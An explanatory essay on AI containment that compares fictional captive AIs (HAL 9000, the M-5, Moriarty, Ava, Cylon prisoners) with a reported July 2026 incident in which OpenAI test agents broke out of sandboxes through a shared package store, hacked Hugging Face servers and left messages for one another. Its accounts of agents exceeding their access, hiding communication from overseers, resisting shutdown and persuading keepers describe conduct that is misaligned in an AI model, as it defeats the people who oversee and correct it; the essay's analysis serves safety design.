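# Locking Up a Dangerous AI: Containment in Fiction and in Practice

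## What it means to lock up an AI

Containment is the practice of keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) system from affecting anything outside a set boundary. Novelists and film-makers explored the idea long before engineers had systems that needed containing. It has since become a practical and expensive problem for the companies that build the most capable models.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spacecraft, kills all but one of the crew after two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. The survivor enters the compartment that houses HAL's circuits and pulls out the modules one at a time until HAL stops working.

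In July 2026, during tests of hacking skill at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, AI models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "quarantining IM1's weights" among its countermeasures. IM1 is OpenAI's label for the unreleased research model behind most of the activity. Quarantining a model blocks access to its weights, the numbers that make it up, and stops its runs without deleting it.

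All of HAL's parts were in one compartment, where the astronaut could reach them. A present-day AI model has no compartment like that, so anyone who wants to lock one up has to decide which of several things to lock.

### The parts of an AI agent

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer stores as files. Anyone with a copy of the files and suitable hardware can run the model. To produce even one word, a computer has to load the weights and calculate with them. The running program that does this is called a process, and many processes can use the same set of weights at once. Stopping a process doesn't change the weights, so someone can start the model again a minute later.

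An agent is an AI model that works on a task in many steps and uses tools such as a command line or a browser. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and a second program, called the harness, passes the request to a sandbox. The sandbox is a restricted computer environment that carries out the action and returns the result. Many tasks also require credentials, the passwords and access tokens that unlock accounts on other systems.

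Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its billing program. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a hosted service that would handle the job roughly as follows. The harness sends the task to the model, which responds with a request to see the code. The service then starts a sandbox and uses the company's access token to copy the program's files into it. When the model sends a request to read a file, change a line or run a test, the harness passes it to the sandbox and returns the result. The harness also keeps a log, which is stored outside both the harness and the sandbox. When the test passes, the agent sends the corrected code to the company's repository without ever handling the token. If the job needs another service, a separate program fetches the right credential from a vault and makes the call, so even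 the harness never has access to the credential.

A small repair has by now involved several machines.

| Part | Where it usually sits | What an intruder or an escaping agent gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer's storage and model servers | A copy of the model to run anywhere with enough hardware |
| Running process | Model servers, often with the harness on another machine | Control over what the model works on, until someone stops it |
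| Sandbox | A separate, disposable environment | A place from which to try other systems |
| Credentials | In careful designs, a vault outside the sandbox | Entry to accounts and services that belong to others |

Anthropic originally kept the harness, the log and the sandbox together in one container, a set of processes walled off from the rest of the computer, so code that the model wrote ran beside the credentials. Tricking the model once could expose the tokens, and anyone who held them could start new sessions without restrictions. The engineers considered issuing tokens with narrower powers, but they judged that this would rest on a guess about what Claude could not do with a limited token, which would get worse as the model improved. They moved the tokens out of reach instead. Anthropic also had practical reasons for the change. The old design lost work whenever a container crashed,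 and the new one cut the typical wait for a first response by about 60 per cent. When something goes wrong, the log allows people to reconstruct the whole run afterwards, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*.

An agent escapes when it reaches something that the boundary should have blocked, through either a flaw or an opening that someone left by mistake. Escaping from a sandbox is different from stealing the weights. The escaped agent acts in new places, but its model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still stop it. In July 2026, agents executed code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers while their models kept running at OpenAI. To take the weights, an agent would have to get into other machines, copy very large files and find hardware elsewhere to run them. The developer could not shut down a copy running on that hardware.

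The distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because programs that an agent has planted elsewhere can keep running after the model stops. An agent that gets out of its sandbox can also reach its developer's internal systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

A quarantine has to deal with each part separately. In a 28 July update to its first notice of the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Deactivation stops the processes, encryption makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key, and restricting access limits who can start the model again.

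### Physical and logical isolation

Physical isolation keeps an AI on separate hardware. Its strictest form is the air gap, in which the computer has no network connection to the outside. For example, a laboratory might keep the machine in a locked room with no network cable or radio link, where operators type in questions and read the answers off a screen.

This is close to the idea behind the AI box, a thought experiment about a powerful AI cut off from the world except for a narrow link to a human. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry by Bloom and Multicore in the wiki of a discussion site for AI safety research, describes two challenges, preventing the AI from interacting with the world and preventing it from persuading its keeper to let it out. An air gap helps only with the first. The entry also lists physical isolation as just one of several strategies, along with limiting what passes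 between the AI and people and periodically resetting its memory.

Logical isolation relies on restrictions that software enforces, often on hardware that the AI shares with other programs. OpenAI's sandboxes used this kind of isolation. They were virtual computers in the cloud, and software determined what code a model could run and whether its actions could reach the outside world. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company controlled the network boundary separately from the agent's working environment, and the rules varied by task. Some tasks had no internet access, but even then the agents could reach an internal store of software packages, because programming tends to require them.

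The agents were not physically disconnected from the internet. They could reach the package store, a service shared by several sandboxes, which had its own internet connection. Keeping the agents off the internet therefore depended on the store's software having no flaws they could find, and it had several. OpenAI has since placed two independent layers of network control around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure.

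The advantages of logical isolation are mostly practical. A developer can create a sandbox when a task needs one, adjust its limits and throw it away afterwards, none of which is easy with a locked room. The drawback is that "no internet access" is a setting, which holds only as long as every program that enforces it works as intended. A developer can also combine the two approaches by putting sandboxes on hardware kept apart from everything else.

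### Containment, alignment and monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) distinguishes containment from two safeguards easily confused with it, alignment and monitoring. Containment, which OpenAI classes as a security measure, limits what a system can access or affect. Alignment means getting a system to behave as its developers intend and to respond to human oversight. Monitoring means watching what the system does so that someone can step in.

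Containment is appealing because a sound boundary holds an AI system even if alignment has failed. Monitoring offers no such guarantee, because an alarm prevents nothing unless a person or a program can act on it in time.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a spaceship's computer, a boxed superintelligence and a coding agent, though these are very different machines. Comparing the answers shows where two cases are alike.

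1. What does the boundary hold? It may be a whole machine, a running process, the actions of an agent or a file of weights. Software makes this harder than it is with human prisoners, because a lock on one copy of the weights does nothing about another copy on another server, or about models that the developer has since derived from the first.

2. Which channels stay open? A channel is any path by which information or effects cross the boundary, including paths that nobody built for the purpose. The AI box has its text link to a human. OpenAI's sandboxes had the package store, which also became a place where agents in separate sandboxes left messages for each other. Whether anyone can find and close every such path is an old question in computer security, which Butler Lampson posed in 1973 as the confinement problem.

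3. Who holds the key? In the AI box it is the gatekeeper, the person who can let the AI out or widen its access. In a company the authority is spread over several teams, and it covers both stopping a run and approving its restart. OpenAI has been writing clearer rules for each decision since July. It also intends to hand part of the key to software, with fully automatic shutdown in severe cases as the eventual goal.

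4. What does anyone still need the captive for? The answer usually explains the open channels. A crew may depend on its computer to keep the ship running, and a boxed AI that could not answer questions would be pointless to build. OpenAI's tests went further and left out safeguards that its public products carry, because their purpose was to measure the most that the models could do. A model in quarantine does no work, which makes it the easiest kind of captive to hold.

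5. What happens if the boundary fails? Behind it there may be a second barrier, or there may be the whole internet. Anthropic's design tries to ensure that an intruder who takes over the sandbox finds no credentials there. OpenAI's new network controls aim to keep any single breach from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks. Much also depends on how soon someone notices, and on whether stopping the model still stops the harm.

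### What each kind of evidence can show

Fiction answers the five questions more fully than any other source because the author decides every answer. Stories show what arrangements people have imagined for containing an AI and where they expected the weak point to be, but they can't tell us how often containment works, since the author chooses whether the AI escapes.

Theory can establish that a certain kind of boundary is possible or impossible for every system that meets stated assumptions, but someone has to inspect a particular data centre to find out whether it meets them. Engineering documents record what the designers intended, but not necessarily how well the system works. Anthropic's article on its agent service, for instance, gives measurements of speed but none of resistance to attack.

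Experiments can measure how often containment fails, but only for the models, tasks and time limits that the experimenters chose. Their results generalize least when the guards are human. In the best-known games, a person plays the captive AI, so the results show how people respond to a persuasive person and are only indirect evidence about a machine.

Case reports show that a failure took place in a working system and harmed someone outside it. Their weakness is that the company whose boundary failed usually holds the records and decides what outsiders may examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, although by OpenAI's account an agent had left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Reports also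 cover only the failures that somebody noticed, so counting them gives a minimum for the number of failures.

Announcements after an incident are good evidence of what developers decided to do, but weaker evidence that the measures work. If a company announces that it has locked away a model's weights, outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether another copy remains on an overlooked server.

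## Stories in which a crew shuts off or seals away its AI

Many of the best-known stories about containing an AI take place on a ship. The crew depends on the computer for air, heat and navigation and can't get away from it, so they have to deal with a dangerous machine using whatever is on board. Some crews try to switch the machine off. Others seal it inside a simulation, put it on a shelf, take it away from Earth or restrict it from the start. Grouping the stories by method makes it easier to tell which weaknesses are specific to one method and which are common to all.

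### Switching it off

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna and appears to be wrong. The two astronauts who are awake, David Bowman and Frank Poole, want to discuss disconnecting the computer where it can't hear them, so they climb into one of the ship's small pods on the pretext of an inspection. HAL closes the pod door when they tell it to, but the pod doesn't move when they then order HAL to turn it. They decide that HAL can no longer hear them and talk freely, but it reads their lips.

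Their test covered only sound. It also relied on HAL to react to any order it heard, so the result would have looked the same whether HAL couldn't hear them or was keeping quiet. The ship's cameras still let HAL follow their conversation, though nobody had installed them for that purpose. Computer-security researchers call such a path a covert channel.

HAL then uses a pod to kill Poole during a repair outside the ship. When Bowman goes out after Poole, HAL refuses to let him back in and cuts off life support to the rest of the crew, who are in hibernation. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock that he opens by hand, then removes HAL's modules one by one. He succeeds because neither step needs HAL's cooperation. HAL controls almost everything else he might have used to stop it, from the pod doors to the life support.

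In Arthur C. Clarke's novel 2001: A Space Odyssey, which he wrote alongside the film, the order to disconnect HAL comes from the astronauts' superiors on Earth, and HAL interrupts the message by faking an antenna failure. The weakness differs from the film's, because the people with the authority to stop HAL can reach the ship only through equipment that HAL runs. The novel also gives HAL a motive, which the film leaves open. HAL's task is to pass on information accurately, but it has orders to hide the mission's real purpose from Bowman and Poole, and it works out that it would no longer have to lie if the crew were dead. HAL's superiors created this conflict, and stronger containment would not have resolved it.

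In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer on the abandoned ship. Some of his colleagues trust HAL less than he does, and they hide a remote cut-off in the machine without telling him. Soon afterwards they need HAL to fire the engines to start their journey home, though HAL will not survive. The cut-off is of little use because it can stop HAL but can't make it fire the engines. HAL fires them in both the novel and the 1984 film, but in the film the crew at first lies to it about the danger, fearing it will refuse, while in the novel it knows from the outset.

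"The Ultimate Computer", an episode of *Star Trek* first broadcast in March 1968, is about a crew that loses the ability to switch off its computer. The starship Enterprise is testing the M-5, which its inventor, Dr Richard Daystrom, designed to run a ship without human help. The M-5 performs its first tasks faster than the crew could, but it also turns off life support in empty parts of the ship and draws more and more power for no clear reason. Daystrom assures everyone that it is working properly. Then the M-5 changes the ship's course and destroys an unmanned freighter, and the captain, James Kirk, orders his officers to take it offline.

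By now a force field protects the M-5. When the crew tries to disconnect its power source, the computer connects itself to the ship's engines, killing a crewman. Two officers attempt a manual override and find that the M-5 has rerouted the controls. During a drill it attacks other ships in its fleet at full power, killing 53 people on one and everyone aboard another. Kirk can't warn the ships because the M-5 has disabled communications.

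Daystrom tries to reason with the machine, which he modelled on his own mind, but he soon starts lamenting his career. Kirk then asks the M-5 its purpose, and it answers that it exists to protect lives. When he argues that it has committed murder, the M-5 agrees, concludes that it must die and shuts itself down.

By that stage, the crew has no physical way to stop the computer. Kirk's argument works only because the M-5 still accepts the purpose that Daystrom gave it, so its remaining alignment saves the ship after containment has failed. The test should have been stopped when the power use first looked odd, but Daystrom, who was best placed to interpret the warning, had spent years building the machine. The shutdown cripples the Enterprise in front of a fleet that has permission to destroy it, and the crew survives because the other commander decides at the last moment to hold his fire.

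### Sealing it in a simulation

In two episodes of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the captive is a simulated person. In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), crew members act out a Sherlock Holmes mystery on the holodeck, a room that produces artificial surroundings and characters. The android Data spoils the game because he knows all the Holmes stories by heart, so the engineer Geordi La Forge asks the computer for an opponent who could defeat Data, when he meant one who could defeat Holmes. The computer takes the request literally and gives its Professor Moriarty the intelligence to match Data, along with access to the ship's computer.

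Moriarty stays inside the holodeck but gains access to the ship's stabilizer controls through the same computer that generates him. Captain Jean-Luc Picard ends the crisis by negotiating. He tells Moriarty that he cannot yet exist outside the holodeck, promises to bring him back if anyone finds a way for him to leave, and saves the program.

Four years later, in "Ship in a Bottle" (1993), an engineer checking the Holmes programs for a fault accidentally restarts Moriarty, who is angry that nobody has kept the promise. He walks out of the holodeck, takes control of the ship and demands that the crew free the woman he loves, another simulated character. Data notices that La Forge is using the wrong hand, an error he had already seen in a holodeck character, and deduces that he, Picard and the engineer never left the holodeck. The ship around them is Moriarty's simulation, and Moriarty now controls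 the real ship with command codes that Picard unwittingly gave to the simulated one.

Moriarty gets a credential by imitating the place where its owner normally uses it, without breaking through any safeguard. Picard uses the same trick, building another simulation inside Moriarty's in which the two characters appear to enter the real world. Moriarty hands back the ship and sets off in a shuttle to explore the galaxy. The crew then moves the program to a small memory device that can simulate a lifetime of adventures for the couple.

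This prison is far more secure than a locked room because Moriarty has no wish to leave, but it works only if he never finds out that he is in one. His own simulation failed because of one detail about handedness, and the episode gives no reason to think Picard's is free of such mistakes. The prison also requires deceiving him permanently. The producers reportedly considered ending the 1988 episode with Picard lying to Moriarty about whether he could leave the holodeck, but Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, rejected the idea because it made Picard look cruel. *Battlestar Galactica* explores at greater length whether anyone owes such a captive honesty or freedom.

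### Putting it in storage

The animated comedy *Star Trek: Lower Decks* treats disposing of a dangerous computer as routine work. In a 2021 episode, two junior officers have to deliver AGIMUS, a computer bent on conquest, to the Daystrom Institute. AGIMUS isn't connected to any other equipment, so it can only talk. When the officers crash on the way, it tries to turn them against each other and persuade one of them to connect it to other equipment. One officer seems to give in but is tricking it. AGIMUS ends up in a storage room with many similar computers, all still making threats.

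The arrangement is structured like an AI box, with an air gap and a human who could bridge it. The joke is that the box is boring and effective. In 2023 the writers brought AGIMUS back by having it claim to know something about a series of attacks on ships, so the officers had to go and ask it.

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) also ends with its villain, an AI called the Entity, in storage. For most of the film, the Entity is spread across the world's computer networks and is taking over nuclear arsenals. No one can unplug it because it is not in any one place, so the heroes have to make it flee into a single storage drive and pull the drive out at the right moment. In the film, this ends the danger, which makes sense only if the Entity moves as a person would, leaving nothing behind. Software normally travels by copying, which leaves the original where it was, so a real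 team would still have to search every other machine for copies.

### Taking it away from Earth

In Garrett's *Unwise Child* (1962), the makers of a dangerous robot have better reasons than usual for not switching it off. The Computer Corporation of Earth has spent eight years teaching the robot, Snookums, at a research station in Antarctica. The robot's brain, an enormous stack of circuits in liquid helium, loses everything it has learned if anyone shuts it down or takes it apart. The machine alone is worth 18 billion dollars, and its makers cannot put a price on the knowledge. That knowledge includes how to make a fusion bomb in a basement, and the engineers suspect that the robot is close to discovering something much worse.

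They can't forbid it to continue. They wanted a machine that would devise its own experiments, and they believe that frustrating this urge would drive it insane and destroy its value. The company and Earth's government therefore build a spaceship around the brain. Only the captain and the navigator know where the ship is going. A second ship will follow to bring the crew home, and the first will stay behind to be dismantled.

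The body that people meet as Snookums weighs 800 pounds and moves on caterpillar treads, with cameras for eyes and jointed metal hands. The brain is in the hold and operates the body by remote control. Snookums doesn't know this and would guess that its brain is in its head. The engineers do know, and they regard the body as replaceable. The arrangement is much like a present-day agent's, in which the model runs on one machine and acts in a sandbox on another.

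The precautions at the Antarctic base are mostly against outsiders. Visitors have their fingerprints and retinas checked, and the security police detain anyone who sees the robot, Snookums, without clearance. Everyone on the project wears an alarm. A child psychologist, Leda Crannon, acts as the robot's keeper and carries a detector to track it. These measures don't prevent the first incident in the book, in which Snookums goes out without permission and calls for help from a blizzard to find out whether a passing engineer, Mike Gabriel, will come. Gabriel walks out into the storm because the robot speaks in a woman's voice, which is the same as Crannon's. When Crannon arrives, she presses her alarm, and the police rush in, turn on Gabriel and demand his identification because he has seen a secret. Their officer apologizes when he finds the security stamp on the card.

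Garrett borrows the robot's built-in rules from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and the first forbids it to harm a human being. The rule doesn't stop the experiment because Snookums doesn't realize that the cold could hurt Gabriel. Snookums is upset when Crannon explains this. A rule against causing harm protects people only from harms the machine can foresee, and Snookums knows very little about people, despite knowing a great deal about physics.

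Its teachers try to limit the danger by controlling what it knows. They have let it meet only adult humans, because they could not give it a definition of "human being" that dealt properly with five-year-olds and chimpanzees. When it plans an experiment that they know to be dangerous, they tell it the answer, and it loses interest. The chief roboticist admits that this method fails as soon as the robot pursues a question nobody can answer. The safeguard is therefore least effective when the robot's work is most original, which is also when the work is most valuable.

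On the ship, Snookums is free to go where it likes, again for the sake of its sanity. The crew receives a list of rules instead. They must not lose their temper with the robot or lie to it, they should warn it that any fact they give may be wrong, and they must admit when they don't know something. The officers find its curiosity so tiresome that one of them has to spend an hour answering its questions while the others play cards.

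Then a vibration in the ship's drive threatens to damage both the ship and the brain. Gabriel, now the engineering officer, estimates that finding the faulty parts could take from ten minutes to twenty hours. Snookums measures the vibration in different parts of the ship and rolls into the engine room uninvited. Gabriel first tells Crannon to get the robot out. Snookums identifies a warped connection, then three faulty generator tubes, and the crew finishes the repair in under half an hour. Afterwards Gabriel remarks that every ship may need a big brain on board.

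He has changed his mind because the robot was right about something urgent when the people were stuck, not because it persuaded him. The episode also shows how hard it is to restrict a system to harmless knowledge, since Snookums's ability to find causes in a mass of measurements makes it both a good mechanic and a danger to Earth.

### Lifting the limits

Unlike *Unwise Child*, the video game *Mass Effect 2* (2010) begins with an AI that its makers have deliberately restricted. EDI, the ship's computer, can advise the crew and help in battle, but built-in blocks keep it away from the ship's main controls. Midway through the story, while the captain is away, attackers board the ship and carry off everyone except the pilot, Joker. EDI tells him that it can save the ship if he removes the blocks. He does, grumbling that people will blame him when machines have enslaved everyone. EDI drives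 off the boarders and remains loyal.

Joker removes EDI's blocks in an emergency, when he is frightened and has only EDI to advise him. The blocks never fail. Players control Joker in this scene and can't continue the game until they free EDI, because the designers needed a free and friendly computer for the rest of the plot. A real operator would have no guarantee that a freed AI would be friendly, and EDI's behavior under restriction could not have shown Joker for certain how it would act once freed. In the third game, players learn that EDI's makers built it partly from a rogue program that the captain had shut down years earlier, so parts of that program survived the shutdown.

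In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), an engineer gradually releases the AI she has contained. In the first film, Gemma built a robot doll, M3GAN, which killed people, and she destroyed its body. In the sequel, she learns that the program has survived, just as a military robot based on the same design escapes from its owners. Gemma needs M3GAN's help, so she puts it in a small toy robot that can do little except talk. This is a sensible form of containment, but a toy can't fight a military robot. Because each concession leaves M3GAN too weak for the job, Gemma makes another, and she ends up building it a powerful new body.

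EDI and M3GAN both repay the trust, so removing an AI's limits doesn't always end badly in fiction. In both stories, an outside threat arrives first, and people then have to decide about the limits with hardly any time to think.

### A captive who works on its visitor

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the founder of a search-engine company, invites a young programmer called Caleb to his remote house to judge whether Ava, a robot in the shape of a woman, is conscious. Caleb talks to her through a glass wall while Nathan watches on cameras. Ava occasionally cuts the power, which turns the cameras off, so that she can tell Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb comes to believe that Nathan will erase her, and he plans to help her escape.

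Nathan then explains that the real experiment was to see whether Ava could use Caleb, who thought he was the examiner, to escape. Nathan had picked him because he was suited to this. Nathan has also been listening during the power cuts through an extra battery-powered camera. He thinks he has caught the plot in time, but Caleb suspected he was listening and had already changed the door controls. Ava gets out, and she and another robot kill Nathan. She leaves Caleb locked in the house.

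Unlike Bowman and Poole, Nathan has considered the obvious weakness and found the hidden channel. His mistake is to see Caleb as part of the apparatus, because Caleb is a skilled programmer who has access to the doors as soon as he takes Nathan's key card. Nathan's monitoring is also excellent, but he learns what Caleb has done a day late. The AI-box games are an attempt to find out how often persuasion like Ava's works on real people.

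### Why the box usually fails

In most of these stories, the AI escapes by a path that exists for ordinary reasons. HAL needs cameras to look after the ship, the M-5 needs power, and Picard has to give his command codes to a computer to use them. The characters guard against other risks, such as being overheard, but leave this path open because they use it every day. OpenAI's internal package store, which gave its agents a way out to the internet in July 2026, also had an ordinary purpose.

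The guards are also less neutral than their job requires. Caleb is the clearest case, because Ava sets out to win him over. Daystrom and Chandra built their machines and defend them from the start. Crannon has looked after Snookums since she was 18 and calls it "honey". Writers evidently found it natural that the person who understands a machine best would also be fond of it, and that this fondness would affect their judgement. A company has a similar difficulty when it decides whether its own product is safe enough to keep running, because it makes money from the product.

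The stories differ most in how much anyone needs the confined AI. HAL and EDI run ships, and Snookums holds knowledge that its owners don't want to lose, so their keepers can't cut them off without giving up something they want. Moriarty does no work for the Enterprise, and the crew can leave him in his memory device indefinitely. The heroes of *The Final Reckoning* want only to be rid of the Entity. In this small set, the AIs that stay confined are the ones nobody needs, and AGIMUS leaves its shelf when someone wants information from it.

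Most of the machines in these stories escape their limits at some point, but that doesn't show that most real ones will, because writers don't choose their subjects at random. Suppose 1,000 ships set out with a dangerous computer on board and ten lose control of it. If novelists write about all ten and only one of the 990 quiet voyages, ten of the eleven stories, or 91 per cent, will contain an escape, although the true rate is 1 per cent. The same stories could exist if the true rate were 50 per cent, so fiction gives no reason for optimism either.

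The early drafts of *2001* show this selection. In the earliest, the computer is a robot called Socrates. During a demonstration, its designer asks it to turn off the oxygen to two sleeping men, and it refuses, citing Asimov's First Law. In a later version, the computer is called Athena. It won't let Bowman leave the ship to recover a drifting antenna because its directives forbid leaving the ship unattended, and he loses time reprogramming it. Both are less dangerous than the computer in the finished film, which does what Socrates refused to do and cuts off the life support of its sleeping crewmates.

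When containment succeeds in these stories, it tends to come at the end. Picard stores Moriarty at the close of the episode, and the Entity goes into its drive in the last part of the film. Another hour with the AI safely contained would have no plot, so these scripts contain little about the inspection and repair that a containment boundary needs year after year.

The captive AI in these stories also tends to occupy one place. HAL has a twin on Earth, SAL 9000, but Bowman only needs to reach the modules in front of him. Even the Entity, which starts out everywhere, has to gather itself into one drive before anyone can defeat it. Fiction is least helpful on this point, because current AI can run in many places at once. The stories are more useful as a source of things to check, such as whether the shutdown order passes through the system it is supposed to stop, and whether the person who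 could open the door has any reason to want it open.

### What the stories do to readers and to models

Companies worried early on about the effect of such stories. IBM advised on *2001*, and its logo appears on some of the props. When the company heard that the plot involved a murderous computer, it agreed to be associated with the film if the film made clear that the failing equipment was not IBM's. The film reached a large audience. The American Film Institute later ranked HAL thirteenth among the greatest film villains, and in 2003 the Robot Hall of Fame in Pittsburgh made HAL one of its first members.

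We know from HAL's fame that people remember it, but not what they came to believe because of it. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare people who grew up with these stories to otherwise similar people who did not, and almost everyone has encountered them. The comparison is possible with language models because a researcher can choose everything a model reads.

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to be helpful and behave well, in a stage called post-training. The pretraining text includes a great deal of writing about AI, much of it alarming. A model might learn from it how AIs are expected to behave, and then behave that way.

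In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how text about AI affects models' behaviour. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with differing shares of synthetic documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AI. More documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while more documents about aligned AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

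The design is well suited to showing cause and effect because the researchers controlled the training text instead of comparing finished models that differ in many other ways. The result supports the view that text about AI in a model's training data can influence how the model acts. It is less clear how far this applies to HAL, because the added documents were synthetic and the researchers deliberately raised their share, whereas a film script is a tiny part of an ordinary collection. The models, at 6.9 billion parameters, were also small compared with those that leading companies now deploy. The misalignment score measures behaviour on a set of tests, so a fall from 45 to 9 per cent does not mean that a model would escape from a sandbox one-fifth as often.

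For developers, the improvement is the more practical half of the result, because removing every story about a murderous computer from the training text would be difficult and would also remove much that a model should know about. Tice and colleagues got their large reduction by adding text about AI that behaves well. By that reasoning, Socrates, the robot that refused to turn off the oxygen, would have made better training material than HAL. They recommend that developers think about alignment during pretraining as well as afterwards.

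## The saboteur in the brig, and what is owed to a captive machine

In the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009), some of the dangerous machines are members of the crew, and their shipmates lock them in the brig, a warship's jail. The series repeats this situation several times with different prisoners and jailers, which makes the results easy to compare.

The prisoners are Cylons. Humans built the first Cylons as robots, and the robots rebelled. After a forty-year truce, they return and destroy almost all of humanity with nuclear weapons. About 50,000 people escape in a fleet of civilian ships, protected by an old warship, the Galactica. The Cylons have now also made flesh-and-blood models that look human, and some of these are living among the survivors. Each model has many copies. When a copy dies within range of the right equipment, its memories pass to a new body, so killing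 a Cylon may only return it to its own side.

### A ship without a network

The Galactica survives the first attack largely because its commander, William Adama, won't let anyone network its computers. The newer warships use a navigation program that a Cylon agent has tampered with, and the Cylons use it to switch the ships off in battle. On the Galactica, each computer works alone, so an intruder who took over one would gain only that one. The crew talk over corded telephones. Working this way is slow and laborious.

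In "Scattered" (2005), the Galactica has lost the rest of the fleet and the crew must find it quickly. One computer would take many hours to work out where the fleet went, but several linked together could do it in minutes. Adama is in surgery, so his deputy, Saul Tigh, allows the link, protected by a series of firewalls. The Cylons break through the firewalls one after another, but the crew finishes the calculation and disconnects the computers in time.

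The Cylons leave a program in the ship's computers, though the crew seems at first to have escaped harm. The program causes faults for several episodes and eventually threatens to give the Cylons control of the ship. Tigh's decision to link the computers was defensible, since the fleet was helpless without the Galactica. His mistake was to assume the danger had ended when they were disconnected, before anyone had established what had come across the link.

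### Killing and interrogating

Isolated computers don't protect the ship from Sharon Valerii, a pilot whose call sign is Boomer. She is a Cylon sleeper agent with false memories of a human childhood, and she doesn't know she is a Cylon. In "Water" (2005), she comes to her senses soaking wet, with explosives in her bag, shortly before bombs empty much of the ship's water supply. Galen Tyrol, who runs the flight deck and is in love with her, helps her hide the evidence.

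Gaius Baltar, a scientist in the fleet, develops a blood test for identifying Cylons, and it correctly shows that Boomer is one. He tells her she is human because he is afraid of what she might do to him if she knew the truth. The crew therefore learns what she is only when she shoots Adama twice in the chest.

Tigh puts Boomer in a cell, and soon afterwards puts Tyrol in with her as a suspect. In "Resistance", Baltar injects Tyrol with poison and demands that Boomer tell him how many Cylons remain in the fleet. She guesses eight, and he hands over the antidote. A sleeper agent who hadn't known she was a Cylon was unlikely to know about the others, but the threat to Tyrol's life made her give a number anyway.

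The crew builds a special cell to hold Boomer more securely. As guards lead her there past an angry crowd, a young mechanic called Cally shoots her dead, for which Adama later gives Cally thirty days in the brig. The crew had planned only to prevent Boomer's escape, and nobody had thought enough about who could reach her. Her death stops the crew from questioning her and also frees her, because she wakes in a new body among the Cylons. At first she argues for better treatment of humans, but she ends up working for the Cylon who hates them most.

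In "Flesh and Bone" (2005) the crew captures Leoben, another model, on a civilian ship, and he claims to have hidden a nuclear bomb in the fleet. Kara Thrace, a pilot known as Starbuck, has him beaten and his head held under water. President Laura Roslin stops the torture, apologises to him and promises that he will be safe if he tells the truth. After he admits that there is no bomb, she has him thrown out of an airlock, saying that people should get rid of a deadly machine that threatens them.

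Roslin kills Leoben partly out of anger, but also because he does harm simply by talking. Before he dies, he whispers to her, falsely, that Adama is a Cylon. She distrusts Adama for some time afterward, so killing Leoben doesn't undo the damage. Allowing him fewer visitors might have prevented it. Killing him also loses trust that the fleet will need later, because a Cylon who hears of his death has no reason to believe the fleet's next promise.

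### Abuse on the Pegasus

A second warship, the Pegasus, has survived under Admiral Helena Cain. Her prisoner is a Cylon known as Gina, who had lived on the ship as a civilian computer specialist and Cain's lover before she helped the enemy board it. In the television film *Razor* (2007), Cain orders her interrogator, Lieutenant Thorne, to use pain, degradation and shame. By the time the two ships meet in "Pegasus" (2005), members of the crew have repeatedly beaten and raped Gina, and she lies on the floor of her cell without reacting to anyone.

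One of the crewmen later says that nobody can rape a machine. If he believed that Gina had no feelings, the treatment made no sense as interrogation, because pain and shame only put pressure on someone who feels them. If she did have feelings, his excuse was false. Starbuck has the same problem when she tells Leoben that a clever machine would switch off its pain and then keeps hurting him.

Baltar instead brings Gina food, speaks to her gently and persuades the guards to leave her alone. She tells him about the resurrection ship, which gives dead Cylons in the area new bodies, and the two crews use this information to destroy it. No other prisoner in the series provides information as valuable. The scene undercuts Cain's claim that she had no alternative, but it doesn't show that kindness works better than torture on real captives, since a scriptwriter decided what Gina would say.

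Thorne carries Cain's policy to the Galactica, where he goes to question another Cylon prisoner and assaults her as well. Tyrol and Karl "Helo" Agathon, an electronic-warfare officer, accidentally kill him while pulling him off her. Cain sentences both men to death, and humanity's last two warships nearly fire on each other. Baltar then frees Gina, who shoots Cain. Months later she sets off a nuclear warhead that Adama had given Baltar for his work on the Cylon test. The explosion kills thousands and eventually leads the Cylons to the planet where the survivors have settled.

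### Using a prisoner and coming to trust her

The prisoner Thorne assaults is a copy of Boomer, with the same face and many of the same memories. She later takes the call sign Athena. The Cylons had sent her to seduce Helo, who was stranded on an occupied planet, but she fell in love with him and changed sides. Roslin wants to throw her out of an airlock too. Athena stays alive because she can guide the crew to a tomb they need to find. Adama tries to strangle her when they meet, then puts her in the cell meant for Boomer.

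In "Flight of the Phoenix" (2005), the program left over from Tigh's network is disabling the ship while a Cylon force closes in. Athena offers to help. Under guard, she pushes a cable into her arm to connect herself to the computers that Adama had tried for years to keep away from Cylons. She wipes the hostile program and sends one of her own to the attacking fighters, which drift while the Galactica's pilots shoot them down. The guards then take her back to her cell.

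No one watching could have told whether she was saving the ship or taking it over. Adama accepted the risk because the ship would probably have been destroyed otherwise, much as Joker did when he freed EDI. But Adama handled the aftermath better. He didn't give Athena permanent access for helping once, and she spent many more months in the cell before he made her an officer.

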